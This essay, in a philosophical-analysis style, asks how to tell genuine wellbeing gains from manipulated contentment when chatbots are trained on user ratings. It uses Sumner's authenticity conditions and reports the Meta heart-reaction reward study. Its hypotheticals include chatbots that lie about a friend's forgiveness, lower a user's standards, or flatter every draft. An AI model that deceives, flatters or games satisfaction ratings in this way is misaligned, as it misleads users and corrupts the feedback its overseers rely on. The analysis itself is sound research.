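# Authenticity conditions on life satisfaction as a test for manipulated contentment

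## Why a satisfied user may not have been helped

Life satisfaction is a person's overall evaluation of their own life. Economists and psychologists usually measure it with a single survey question. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), which guides national statistics offices, gives the standard wording: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). By the OECD's count, close to 90% of its member states, which are mostly rich countries, collect such data. Part of the question's appeal is that it is quick to answer. In *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?* (2020), the philosopher Michael Plant puts the time needed at 30 seconds or less, compared with about 40 minutes for a method in which people split the previous day into episodes and score each one. Plant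 also gives a reason of principle, which is that the question lets people judge their lives by their own standards.

The words "these days" are meant to draw out a considered judgement rather than a passing mood. For the same reason, the OECD tells survey designers to ask the question early and keep it away from anything that stirs strong emotions or frames how people read it. This advice is hard to follow when studying what a chatbot has done for its users, because a long talk about a lost friend strongly frames any question that comes after it. Even if the mood wears off and the higher rating stays, the rise could have two causes. The person's life may have improved, or they may judge it differently because their beliefs about it or their standards have changed. Their life affects the rating only through what they believe about it. A rise that comes from distorting someone's beliefs or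 standards is induced contentment.

Whether the difference matters depends on what wellbeing is, which philosophers dispute. Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in pleasure minus pain, so how well a life goes depends only on how it feels from the inside. Subjective theorists hold that things are good for a person only through that person's own favourable attitudes, such as wanting them or being satisfied with them. Objective theorists hold that some things are good for people whatever they think of them. Hooker (2015), in *The Elements of Well-Being*, defends a list of pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Heathwood argues against such lists in *Happiness and Well-Being* with the example of Ira, a contented man who kept up friendships through his twenties out of duty, got nothing from them that he wanted, and wondered after letting them go why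 he had waited. A list that includes friendship implies that these friendships made Ira's life better, which Heathwood finds hard to believe. Philosophers also disagree about how to classify the theories. Plant counts hedonism as objective, because a hedonist thinks pleasure is good for someone whether or not that person thinks it matters. A theory that equates wellbeing with life satisfaction is subjective on any of these classifications, since it makes wellbeing depend only on the person's own verdict.

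### The experience machine

The best-known argument that feeling content is not enough comes from *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974). Nozick describes a tank in which scientists stimulate your brain to give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While in the tank, you think it is all really happening. He asks whether you would plug in for life, and expects people to refuse for three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them; they want to be a certain sort of person, which someone floating in a tank is not; and they want contact with a reality deeper than anything humans have made.

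In 1989, Nozick described a case closer to ordinary life than the experience machine. A person takes pride in artistic work that critics and friends only pretend to admire. The person's apparently faithful partner has secret affairs, and their apparently loving children detest them. The person never finds out. Few people would wish this life on their own children, however good it feels. Nozick's explanation is that the deceived person wanted these things to be true and took pleasure in them only because they seemed true. Unlike the machine's customers, who choose to enter it, this person did not choose to be deceived, so the case avoids a feature of the machine that could mislead. Hooker concludes that people can feel satisfied with their lives while deluded about nearly everything except whether they feel satisfied.

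The experience machine is weaker evidence against hedonism than textbooks long assumed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* collects the surveys. In two of them, 84% and 71% of participants declined to plug in. But when Felipe De Brigard asked a small sample to imagine that they were already on the machine, only 13% chose to leave it for reality, which suggests that many of the original participants refused because they were attached to the life they already had. Dan Weijers asked about a stranger who had already spent half of her life plugged in, and 55% chose the pleasant simulation for her. Philosophers have since moved to a cleaner comparison between two lives that feel exactly alike, one real and the other simulated. Most people's intuitions seem to favour the real one, though critics suspect that people morally approve of a life that does some good in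 the world and let this affect their judgement of whose life goes better for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism after only a brief look at the thought experiment, and that seems right. Still, even a convinced hedonist has reason to worry about false comfort in practice, because people outside the machine tend to discover the truth and are hurt when they do.

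The machine's customers all have false beliefs, so the example does not cover people who have every relevant fact and are content only because they have learned to want less. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for wants or standards that people have lowered to fit poor circumstances. Heathwood quotes L. W. Sumner's remark that adaptive preferences are the main reason to doubt any subjective theory of welfare. Sumner still defends a subjective theory, one that counts satisfaction only when it is informed and autonomous.

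### How ratings become a training reward

Chatbots learn from ratings humbler than the life satisfaction question. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and in outline it goes like this:

1. A chatbot writes two replies to the same message, and a person picks the better one.
2. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the preference model, which takes in a conversation and a reply and puts out a score, *r*. They fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring reply X to reply Y comes out as 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(X) − *r*(Y)))). This is the Bradley–Terry formula. Equal scores mean even odds, and the odds on X grow with its lead.
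3. Developers adjust the chatbot so that its replies earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

By the third step, the chatbot trains on the preference model's scores, which predict what a person would have picked, instead of on people's actual choices.

The raters can also be ordinary users instead of hired annotators, and they can react to a single reply instead of comparing two. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how a team at Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The team collected a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the latest message, the reply, and whether it got a heart, and trained a model to predict the probability of a heart. Over ten versions of the chatbot,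 the model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users. The team then added this prediction to the chatbot's training reward, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In live tests, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%.

As side effects, helpfulness and safety scores fell and the chatbot's tone became more bubbly. When hearts carried too much weight, it began closing conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!". The heart predictor also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, since users seldom reward a refusal. Han and colleagues do not claim that hearts measure satisfaction directly, and they warn that the predictor on its own would mostly capture positive tone.

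When a user talks about a quarrel with a friend, the preference model's inputs are the text of the conversation and the reply, and its training label records whether somebody liked that reply. None of this data shows whether the friend ever called back. A preference model can learn to score a lie below the truth, but only if the people whose choices trained it gave lies lower ratings. If they rate false comfort as highly as true comfort, as users sometimes do, the model that best fits their ratings gives both the same score. Outside accuracy checks help with public facts but not much with this case, because no annotator knows whether the friend has forgiven the user.

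Replacing the heart with the 0 to 10 question would not be enough either. That question is at least about the person's life, which is the right subject, instead of the chatbot's reply. But the answer would still depend on the person's beliefs and standards. A chatbot can influence both directly in one sitting, whereas mending a friendship takes longer and needs the friend's cooperation.

### Ratings that come too early

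People give most of this feedback as ratings during or just after a conversation, before they know its consequences. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), a perspective paper from Google Research and Google DeepMind, argues that this is a structural fault. It defines "alignment myopia" as treating what users prefer in the moment as a good guide to what will benefit them over time. It groups the possible harms under four headings (cognitive capacity, social health, affective wellbeing, and identity and agency) and, for each, compares what users gain immediately with what they may lose through repeated use.

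Chatbots may affect social health by changing how people handle conflict. Someone who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot may go into the real one with more confidence. But Denton and colleagues cite research in which flattering chatbots left people less inclined to see their own part in a conflict and less willing to repair the relationship. They also cite work suggesting that such chatbots make human company feel more effortful over time. Rehearsal and flattery can both be pleasant, and users may well rate them equally highly right afterward.

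The paper reviews existing evidence and reports no new experiments, so it makes only a modest claim about training, that rewarding momentary satisfaction can enable or worsen these harms but is not their only cause. Denton and colleagues also acknowledge that the remedy would be difficult. Diary studies and panels that follow people for months are hard to scale, and when someone's friendships weaken, it is hard to trace this to one habit of one chatbot among everything else in that person's life.

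They draw a further warning from recommender systems, the software that picks what people see on social media and video sites. Their developers learned to distrust clicks and turned to longer-term measures, mostly retention and engagement, but these can also rise with addiction. The same doubt applies to the hearts, which Han and colleagues chose partly because they correlate with retention. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This links hearts to a longer-term outcome, but that outcome is still more use of the chatbot.

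Denton and colleagues note that standards of wellbeing differ between people and cultures, and they do not propose to overrule users with one fixed idea of the good life. They say a developer who trains for long-term welfare should state whose welfare it is, over what period, and by which values. This does not solve the harder problem that the chatbot may have changed the user's judgement, which could still affect the rating if the developer waits six months and asks again.

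### Four users

Suppose four people have each fallen out with a close friend. Each answers the life satisfaction question with a 5, talks it over with a chatbot, and then answers with an 8.

The chatbot helps A see what went wrong and write an apology, and A and the friend make up. It falsely tells B that the friend has forgiven B. It persuades C that friends generally let people down and that it is wiser to expect little from them. C's friendship stays broken, but C no longer minds. D was sure, wrongly, that the friend was still angry, and the chatbot shows D good evidence to the contrary, such as a warm message that D had misread.

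| User | The friendship | The user's belief about it | The user's standards | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repaired | True | Unchanged | 5 to 8 |
| B | Still broken | False | Unchanged | 5 to 8 |
| C | Still broken | True | Lowered | 5 to 8 |
| D | Sounder than D had feared | False before, true now | Unchanged | 5 to 8 |

A reward based on these ratings would score the four conversations equally, and each obvious fix has a flaw. Checking whether anything changed outside the user's head singles out A, but it groups D, who learned the truth, with B, whom the chatbot deceived. Checking whether the user's beliefs are true separates D from B, but C still passes, since C need not believe anything false about the friend. Asking again later would probably expose B, who is likely to stop answering 8 as the friend stays silent, but C, who expects nothing, may go on answering 8 for years.

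Theories of wellbeing also disagree about which of the four the chatbot helped. If all four feel equally good now, a hedonist can distinguish them only by what B is likely to feel later. An objective list theorist who counts friendship as a good will look at the friendships, which A and D have and B and C lack. Anyone who equates wellbeing with reported satisfaction must credit each of them with the same gain of three points.

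## Sumner's theory of wellbeing as authentic happiness

In *Welfare, happiness, and ethics*, L. W. Sumner (1996), a philosopher at the University of Toronto, identifies wellbeing with informed and autonomous satisfaction, which he calls authentic happiness. He mostly uses the word "welfare" for wellbeing. He starts close to the view that all four users get the same three points, then gives reasons for deducting some of those points.

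### What Sumner keeps from hedonism

Sumner's theory grew out of an earlier article, *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992), which separates how a pain feels from how much it matters to the person who has it. Sumner recalls the pain in his leg muscles after his first marathon and says he would have felt cheated without it. Some lobotomy patients report that they still feel pain but no longer mind it. He concludes that suffering, not the sensation of pain, makes a life go worse. Suffering is a response to a whole situation and depends on the person's hopes, fears and values. Enjoyment is the corresponding response that makes a life go better. He also keeps the hedonist's idea that nothing can make a life better or worse for someone unless it affects their experience. He therefore rejects theories that equate wellbeing with getting what one wants, since a wish can come true after the person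 who had it has died.

People care whether the things they enjoy are real. Sumner has reservations about using the experience machine as evidence of this, because anyone deciding whether to plug in will worry about power failures and sadistic operators. He also doubts that an occasional evening of illusion leaves people worse off. He puts more weight on the hurt and anger people feel when they find out that their achievements, or other people's feelings for them, were an elaborate deception. These reactions are hard to explain if people only wanted the appearance. A hedonist who tells them that real and illusory affection are equally valuable if they feel the same is overriding their judgment about their own lives.

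In 1992 Sumner tentatively tried to fix the problem by requiring that the object of the enjoyment exist. For example, you have to be playing tennis to enjoy a game of tennis. Under that rule, B is not enjoying the friend's forgiveness, whatever B might think about it later, because the friend has not forgiven B. Sumner's 1996 theory gives more weight to B's own judgment.

### From happiness to authentic happiness

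Sumner's 1996 theory defines happiness as a stable positive attitude towards one's life, with a cognitive and an affective part. The cognitive part is a judgement that one's life measures up well against one's own standards or expectations. The affective part is a feeling of being fulfilled by it. In *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, Hawkins points out that narrow experience can distort both. Someone who has only known bad treatment may judge a bad life acceptable, and may also feel about as good as they think a person like them can expect to feel.

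A survey answer is only evidence of this attitude, and Sumner wants it to be relevant, sincere and considered. A relevant answer is about how the person's life is going for them, rather than, for example, how virtuous it is. A considered answer expresses a settled view instead of a passing mood. If B types an 8 to please a friendly chatbot, the answer is insincere, and if B types it because a good conversation has just lifted B's mood, it may not be considered.

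A person's report of life satisfaction is authoritative if it meets the authenticity conditions, and nobody else needs to confirm that the things they are satisfied with are worth having. A rating of 8 stands unless there is reason to think that it does not reflect the person's own priorities. Sumner recognises two such reasons, lack of information and lack of autonomy.

Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, explains the information condition with a businessman whose family and colleagues deceive him, so that he is satisfied with a life he does not have. The case resembles Nozick's deceived artist. For Sumner, the facts that count concern parts of life that clearly matter to the person, and a person is informed enough when learning more would not change how they evaluate their life.

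Sumner does not prescribe how the evaluation should change. Once the businessman learns everything, he might call his life a farce, or he might say that he was cheated but his life was great anyway. According to Sumner, neither answer is the right one. The businessman had wellbeing during the deception if he stands by his life, but not if he disowns it. Under this principle, the subject's sovereignty, the person and not the theorist decides how much a fact or influence matters to their wellbeing.

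The autonomy condition is Sumner's answer to adaptive preferences. His examples include the hopeless beggar, the landless labourer and the dominated housewife, each of whom reports being satisfied. He suspects that indoctrination or exploitation has lowered their standards. The problem, he writes in a passage Petersen quotes, is that "they have never had the opportunity to form their own values at all".

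On this theory, A and D keep their gains. B loses them if, as seems likely, B would withdraw the rating of 8 on learning that the friend is still angry. C is harder, because the answer depends on how the chatbot changed C's standards, and people often change each other's minds legitimately. Sumner does not commit himself to one account of autonomy, so the theory as it stands does not settle C's case. In a later essay, *Something in Between*, he grants that the theory needs much more elaboration.

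### Why Sumner does not just add friendship

Sumner refuses to claim that friendship, or anything else, is good for people, so he cannot use that claim to explain why C is worse off. Badhwar sets out his reasons in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being* before answering them. When a theorist requires a good life to contain things of independent value, Sumner asks what kind of value this is. If the things must be good for the person, the account is circular, because it relies on the idea it was meant to explain. If they must be morally good, or examples of human excellence, it is unclear why they should benefit the person. For example, an honest and generous man can still lose his wife to a neighbour and his money to false friends. Sumner also asks who would decide which lives are worth living.

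Badhwar replies that measuring wellbeing by a standard of personal benefit is no more circular than using weights to weigh potatoes, provided one can say something informative about the standard. She offers two traits, autonomy (thinking for oneself about important matters) and "reality-orientation" (the disposition to seek the truth about them and live accordingly). She says the unhappy saint shows that virtue is not enough for wellbeing, though it might still be necessary. To the worry about philosopher kings, she answers that one can judge that someone's life is going badly without telling them so.

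Badhwar is right about the circle, because a theorist who names friendship or truth-seeking makes a definite claim that could be false. But the theorist still has to show that people who lack the named thing are worse off even if they know they lack it and do not care, and the potato example does not help show this. Kraut's *Human Diversity and the Nature of Well-Being* disputes a different part of Sumner's case, the rule that a theory of wellbeing must not rank some kinds of life above others. Kraut agrees that many kinds of life are good to live, but argues that what they share is the flourishing of our natural capacities. If so, an objective theory can recognize many kinds of good life.

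Badhwar requires people to understand the important aspects of their own lives, so B fails her test even if B would laugh off the lie on discovering it. For Sumner, that reaction would be enough for B's contentment to count as authentic.

### Where three rivals draw the line

Other philosophers have tried to base wellbeing on the person's own psychology while discounting the wrong kind of contentment. Fred Feldman describes a version of hedonism in which pleasure means being pleased about something, and being pleased about something true is worth more than being equally pleased about something false. B's pleasure at being forgiven therefore loses value, and nobody has to find out what B would say. C's contentment keeps most of its value because C is not deceived about the friend, so this version of hedonism does little to discount contentment that comes from lowered standards.

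Valerie Tiberius ties wellbeing to a person's satisfaction with life as judged by "appropriate" values. According to Badhwar, these values fit the person's emotional nature and would not be undermined by new information about the values or the person. If C is sociable, expecting little from friends does not suit C, and the 8 is induced contentment, however gently the chatbot brought it about. If C has always been happiest alone, the change may be an improvement. Sumner would ask where C's new standards came from, while Tiberius would ask whether they fit C. Badhwar objects that values can fit a person perfectly and still be worthless, as when someone lives to discriminate against a particular group.

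Daniel Haybron thinks of wellbeing as self-fulfilment, and central to this is whether a person's emotional life suits their nature. On this view, if C rates their life 8 but is lonely and tense, C is not doing well. Haybron also distrusts such ratings. The parts of a life are hard to compare, so any single verdict on it is largely arbitrary. People may also be satisfied with a life they think is going badly, because it could be worse. A rating could therefore rise from 5 to 8 even though the person's life had not improved and nobody had deceived or manipulated them.

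In *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, the later version of his 2020 paper, Plant (2025) thinks a life satisfaction theorist can answer both complaints. The view is appealing because it lets people decide for themselves how to add up the parts of their lives. They also seem able to treat satisfaction as a matter of degree, since 96 to 99% of people answer the survey question about it, and those who report more dissatisfaction with their jobs are more likely to leave them. This is a fair defence of the scale, but it does not show that C isn't lonely.

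### Leaving the weight of facts to the person

In *Authentic Happiness*, Bognar (2010) distinguishes extreme from moderate subjectivism and argues that Sumner's characterisation of authenticity commits him to the extreme kind. Sumner's reason for rejecting a stricter information condition shows how this could happen. He objects that the stricter condition would dictate to people "how much their deviation from an ideal epistemic standpoint should matter to them" (quoted in *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare*, 2010).

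Suppose a fifth user, E, hears the same lie as B, and both say that friendship matters a great deal to them. When they learn the truth, B is devastated and E doesn't mind. Sumner has to say that B's contentment was not wellbeing and that all of E's was, because in his theory facts affect the result only through the person's reaction to them, and no standard governs that reaction. He therefore cannot say that E is making a mistake. A more moderate subjectivist could say that E is mistaken by E's own values, because anyone who values friendship has reason to mind a fake reconciliation.

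The reaction may also change over time. Petersen imagines someone who, once informed, decides that an earlier happy period contained no wellbeing, but later, with different values, decides that it did. Both judgments are informed and autonomous, and Sumner gives no explicit rule for choosing between them. If the latest judgment is always the correct one, how well a person was doing at thirty can keep changing until they die.

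Sumner's best reply is that the shrug has to be authentic too. If E shrugs because the chatbot has spent months teaching E that the truth about other people hardly matters, the shrug may not be E's own. Or perhaps E never cared about this friend as much as B did, in which case the two verdicts ought to differ. But someone might care, know the facts, be under nobody's influence and still not mind. Sumner has to take that person's word for it. This is a real weakness, though a tolerable one, since the alternative is for somebody else to decide how much E should mind. Anyone applying the information condition therefore has to check the facts and also find out, or guess, how the person would react to them.

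### The hospital visit

Petersen also challenges Sumner on how to treat satisfaction that fails the authenticity conditions. In Petersen's example, you have time to visit one of two acquaintances in hospital, who are equally badly off and will both die in about three months. You dislike the first man and would go only to spare your conscience, but he would be very happy because he would think you had come out of liking for him. If he knew the truth, he would say the visit had done him no good. The second man already knows that you dislike him and why you would come, and he would enjoy the visit a little.

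Sumner is a welfarist: he thinks that only wellbeing matters morally for its own sake. Together, his views imply that the first man's great happiness gives you no reason to visit him, so the second man's slight benefit decides the matter. This does not seem right to Petersen, who considers two replies and thinks that each would make Sumner give up part of his view. Sumner could say that happiness based on a lie matters morally although it is not wellbeing, but then he would have to give up welfarism. Or he could say that it is wellbeing but counts for less, a possibility he mentions himself. Then the authenticity conditions would no longer be necessary for wellbeing, and failing to meet them would only reduce how much a given amount of happiness contributes to it.

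A discount seems the better choice. Some of what the first man enjoys, such as the conversation and the break in a long afternoon, does not depend on believing that you like him, and even the rest comforts him while it lasts. With a discount, B's relief is worth something, though less than three points, and we have to weigh it against what B will feel on finding out.

Sumner's conditions have odder results for unhappiness. In another of Petersen's cases, a stranger holds a gun to your head, says he will shoot at the count of ten, counts, and walks away. The gun was a toy. If uninformed satisfaction is not wellbeing, by the same rule your uninformed terror was not bad for you, although those were some of the worst moments of your life. In the doctoral thesis *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, Mathison (2018) argues that Sumner's conditions may be plausible in an account of wellbeing but are implausible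 in an account of ill-being.

D was unhappy because of a false belief about the friend, so if that unhappiness never counted, the chatbot relieved D of nothing by showing D the truth. Sumner can answer that most people who learned that the gun was a toy would still call the ten seconds awful, and that this informed verdict is the one that counts. This answer works for terror, which is bad because of how it feels, but less well for D's rating of 5, a judgement about D's life that D now thinks was mistaken. For a test of manipulated contentment, it is simpler to apply the two conditions only to satisfaction and take distress at face value.

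### Whether satisfaction is wellbeing at all

Plant rejects the theory's basic claim that people get to decide what makes their lives go well. Suppose that yesterday you thought the only thing that mattered was having studied some philosophy, which you have done, and today you think the only thing that matters is being King of England, which you are not. On this theory, your wellbeing has fallen from the maximum to the minimum overnight, though only your opinion has changed. In an earlier draft, *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant adds that the theory would let anyone have a perfect life just by judging that they have one.

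Plant argues that the authenticity conditions restrict how people reach a judgement about their lives but not what they base it on, so an informed and unmanipulated person could be fully satisfied with life because Paris is the capital of France. He adds that believers in the theory should be excited to encourage people to rate their lives as perfect, as an alternative to making them richer. He was writing about public policy, but a chatbot could also do this, and more cheaply than any government. Sumner can at least object if the encouragement is manipulative.

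The self-made perfect life, in which a person awards themselves a 10 for the sake of argument, needs a different answer. Sumner's satisfaction includes a feeling of fulfilment and must be stable, so this person does not yet have it. Plant considers the related reply that the judgement must be sincere, and answers it with the example of a gay man from a deeply religious family who cannot give up the belief that his actions are wrong, though he would like to. If sincere beliefs have authority, his life is going badly because of a belief he wishes he did not hold. Sumner could respond that the man may not have formed the belief autonomously.

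These replies deal with overnight conversions, but not with someone who has slowly, sincerely and knowingly learned to want only what they have. Sumner must count that person as doing very well, and some would call them wise. Plant thinks this account of wellbeing gets things backwards, because people should judge that their lives are going well when they are, and that judgment cannot be what makes their lives go well.

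Plant's other main objection concerns creatures that never judge their lives. A dog in a fire has no opinion of its life as a whole, so on a strict life satisfaction theory the fire does not make the dog worse off. Sumner anticipated this by requiring authentic judgements only of those who can make them. Other sentient creatures fare well or badly according to whether they find life agreeable or disagreeable. Plant objects that this makes pleasure good and pain bad whatever the subject thinks of them, which the theory was supposed to rule out. Sumner can reasonably reply that enjoyment and suffering are the only point of view a dog has on its life, so treating them as authoritative is in the spirit of the theory. He still needs to explain how adults' ordinary pleasures and pains count alongside their overall judgement of their lives.

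Plant nonetheless thinks life satisfaction scores capture something important, and he recommends using them while looking for better measures. Someone who agrees with him can still use Sumner's conditions to check evidence of wellbeing rather than to define it. B's score of 8 is a poor guide to whether B has what B wants or has a friend.

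## Deciding what the person must know

B is more satisfied than before because of a lie about a friend. To call this satisfaction uninformed, a tester first has to say what would make it informed. There are at least three versions of the information condition:

- Under the truth version, the beliefs behind the satisfaction must be true.
- Under the justification version, the person must have good reasons for those beliefs, even if some of them turn out to be false.
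- Under the survival version, the person's evaluation of their life must not change when they learn the facts.

Sumner adopts the survival version, in keeping with the subject's sovereignty. *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare* notes that he rejects the stricter justification version because he thinks it dictates to people.

The versions are easy to confuse. Petersen first states Sumner's condition as a ban on satisfaction that rests on false beliefs, and infers that the deceived businessman had no wellbeing. He then has to add a separate rule that lets the businessman decide in retrospect that he did have wellbeing. The survival version doesn't need this rule, because under it the businessman's wellbeing already depends on what he would say if he learned the truth.

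Two examples show where the verdicts differ. In Petersen's telling, the businessman's children are nice to him so they can borrow the car, and his business partner is embezzling from a company that will soon go bankrupt. Suppose everyone pretends convincingly and he has no grounds for suspicion. Sumner's other example is a woman who has long relied on the devotion of an unfaithful partner. Suppose her friends have warned her and she has found hotel receipts, but she has explained it all away.

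| Case | Truth | Justification | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businessman who would call his life a farce | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Businessman who would call his life great anyway | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Woman who would call the years with her partner a waste | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Woman who would be glad of those years anyway | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Woman with the same receipts and warnings, whose partner is in fact faithful | Passes | Fails | Passes |

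The justification version is the worst of the three at detecting deception, because a good liar gives people good reasons to believe the lie. The businessman passes the test only because the people around him are convincing, and a chatbot that invented convincing evidence would help its users pass it too.

The truth version works better but can miss omissions. Suppose a chatbot that can read B's messages tells B, truthfully, that the friend has kept an old photo of the two of them. It leaves out that the friend has asked people never to mention B again. B might hope for the best without believing anything false, and still withdraw the rating of 8 after hearing the rest.

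David Enoch questions why anyone who treats a person's verdict as final would ask for a better-informed one. He compares this to charging a watch's battery, which we do because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery would do no harm. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information gives people a more accurate idea of what they are judging. A woman may desperately want to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Sobel is writing about desires, but his answer also works for satisfaction. B's rating of 8 is a verdict on a life in which the friend has forgiven B, which is not the life B has.

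### Which verdict counts

Petersen's toy gun is a problem for the truth version, since your terror rested on a false belief, but not for the justification version, because anyone with a gun to their head has good reason to be afraid. Under the survival version, the result depends on which question we ask. Petersen points out that if you had known the gun was a toy, you would just have run away and not been miserable. This shows that the information would have prevented the feeling. But Sumner's condition is about evaluations, so the test is whether you would still call those seconds awful after learning the gun was a toy, as most people would.

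The wording also matters for comfort. B may be glad to have had one evening of relief and still withdraw the rating of 8, so a tester who wants to know about B's life should ask about that rather than about the evening.

Petersen goes further and argues that if you never learn the gun was a toy, you never find out whether those seconds were bad for you, and that by the same reasoning none of us knows whether our lives are going well now. This seems too strong, because the survival version makes wellbeing depend on what a person would say, and we can often predict that fairly well. When there is no sign of deception, a tester can accept the rating.

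A harder case is the person whose informed verdict on an earlier period keeps changing as their values change. Petersen thinks Sumner can keep the information condition but needs to specify it further. One way is to ask what the person would have said at the time if they had known the missing facts, judging by the standards they held then. If B stops caring about friends at fifty, B's relaxed view of the lie at that age does not show that B was doing well at thirty.

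A drawback of this rule is that it also ignores people who really have grown wiser. In practice, it also means that the longer a tester waits, the more likely the person's standards are to have changed, and the less the tester can learn from the answer about the original satisfaction.

### People who would rather not know

Petersen also imagines a businessman who enjoys his life, suspects that some facts might spoil it, and would prefer not to hear them. Petersen guesses that more people would hesitate to deny that this man's life contains wellbeing. Using an idea of Fred Feldman's, he suggests that the original example may persuade us partly because we find it hard to imagine such a large deception staying hidden, and so we picture the misery of finding out.

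Under the survival version, the reluctant businessman probably fails. He avoids the facts because he expects them to end his satisfaction, and his expectation is evidence that they would. Yet if people decide how much facts matter to them, they may also be able to decide not to hear some. Sumner admits in his 1992 article that people sometimes choose a comfortable delusion over a bitter truth and cling to it. The philosopher James Griffin says he prefers bitter truth in important areas of life, but even he would give up control of his own fate to a personal despot whose record was much better than his. Sumner asks what the right exchange rate between inner experience and reality could be, and calls the complications mind-boggling.

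A tester does not need that exchange rate, because she can conclude that a man's satisfaction is uninformed and still leave him in peace. Declining a fact also differs from being deceived about it. A patient who asks a chatbot not to give her survival statistics knows that something is missing from her picture and rates her life with that in mind, whereas B doesn't know that anything is missing. It seems reasonable to leave out a fact that a person has knowingly declined, as long as they understood what sort of fact it was and the chatbot did not talk them into declining it.

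Some people's view of their life does not change when they hear the facts. Bognar describes a depressed person who is unmoved by true good news. Under the survival version, this person's low opinion of their life counts as informed, although it looks more like a symptom of depression. Applying the condition only to satisfaction avoids this case but not the opposite one, a euphoric user who answers 10 whatever anyone tells them. Their rating survives because it does not depend on the facts. A tester could check for this by asking the user to imagine losing something they say they love. If the rating stays at 10 even then, the fact that it survived the other information is very little evidence that the satisfaction is authentic.

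### Why nobody can know everything

A tester could try to avoid choosing which facts the person must know by requiring them to know every fact. Many philosophers who tie wellbeing to informed desires take this approach, defining a person's good by what they would want if fully informed. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable, and Connie Rosati criticized it the following year.

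Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarises an argument that both of them make. To be fully informed, you would have to know how events feel to someone leading each sort of life open to you. To compare those lives, you would have to occupy all of their points of view at once, but some points of view exclude each other. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Someone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left with which to prefer either.

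Living the lives one after another does not obviously help. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the forum LessWrong that outlines Sobel's argument, distinguishes a judge who remembers the earlier lives from one who forgets each life before starting the next. The judge who remembers knows too much to live the later lives as an ordinary person would. The judge who forgets may reach different verdicts at different times, and there is no agreed way to combine them.

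Rosati also objects that the fully informed person may no longer be you. Norlin describes her example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults and lacks the empathy to see how this hurts them. A version of this woman who understood the hurt would need that empathy. The actual woman might care no more about that version's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares about the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with it. Shemmer adds the case of an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. If learning a great deal changes people in these ways, their new verdict may reflect the change more than the facts.

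Gwern replies that the argument about comparing lives assumes a judge who must never make a mistake, and fails without that assumption. Norlin's reply is more useful here. Rosati's objections apply to people who know everything about their options, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept an account that required only what a person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, likewise treats being informed as a matter of degree. How much information people need can vary with who they are and what they are choosing.

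Sumner requires that no further information would change the person's evaluation. This does not mean that they must live every possible life, but it sets no limit on the information that counts, and a test needs a limit. Let K be the facts that the tester discloses, *S* the person's present rating, and *S*(K) the rating they would give, by the same standards, after taking in K. On Sumner's condition, *S*(K) must equal *S* for every relevant K, so someone who would rate their life higher on learning the truth also counts as uninformed. A test for induced contentment can require only that *S*(K) is not lower than *S* for one well-chosen K.

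### Facts about the life and facts about the chatbot

Suppose a sixth user, F, shows a chatbot a draft of a novel. The chatbot calls it extraordinary, and F's life satisfaction rises from 5 to 8. Some of the facts that could change F's mind are about F's life, such as how good the novel is and what publishers think of it. Others are about the chatbot, such as the fact that it praises almost every draft this warmly.

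The fact about the chatbot takes away F's reason for thinking the novel good, but doesn't show that it is bad. If the novel is good, F still passes the truth version. F fails the justification version whether or not the novel is good. Under the survival version, the result depends on what F cared about. The 8 might survive if F enjoyed the praise but cared more about the writing. It would not survive if F was happy mainly because someone had at last singled the book out.

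Petersen's two hospital patients differ in a similar way, because only the first man's happiness depends on a false belief about why his visitor came. A user who knows that a chatbot flatters everyone may still enjoy the flattery, as the second man enjoys his visit. Under the survival version, a tester has no reason to discount that enjoyment.

Facts about the chatbot are also often easier to establish. A tester may be unable to find out whether B's friend has forgiven B, but can often establish that the chatbot had no contact with the friend and no evidence for what it told B. Learning this would leave B not knowing whether the friend is still angry, and B's new rating would show how much of the 8 depended on the chatbot's word. Such facts will usually matter much less for users like A, who would still have the friend back after learning that the chatbot suggests much the same apology to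 everyone.

### Choosing what to disclose

The philosopher Richard Brandt limited the relevant information to the accepted science of the person's day, facts supported by publicly accessible evidence, and the principles of logic. Hawkins discusses two fictional characters in abusive marriages and notes that this is already much more than either of them knows. Brandt's limit works well as a limit on what a tester may assert, because it rules out guesses about the friend's private feelings and disputed claims that a chatbot does or does not care for its users.

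Within that limit, a tester could build the list like this:

1. Before the conversation, ask the person which parts of their life matter most to them. Sumner's condition covers only those parts.
2. Go through the conversation for claims that could have raised the rating, and for important facts that the chatbot left out.
3. Keep what the evidence supports, including good news. Almost anyone's satisfaction would fall if a stranger read out only the discouraging truths about their life.
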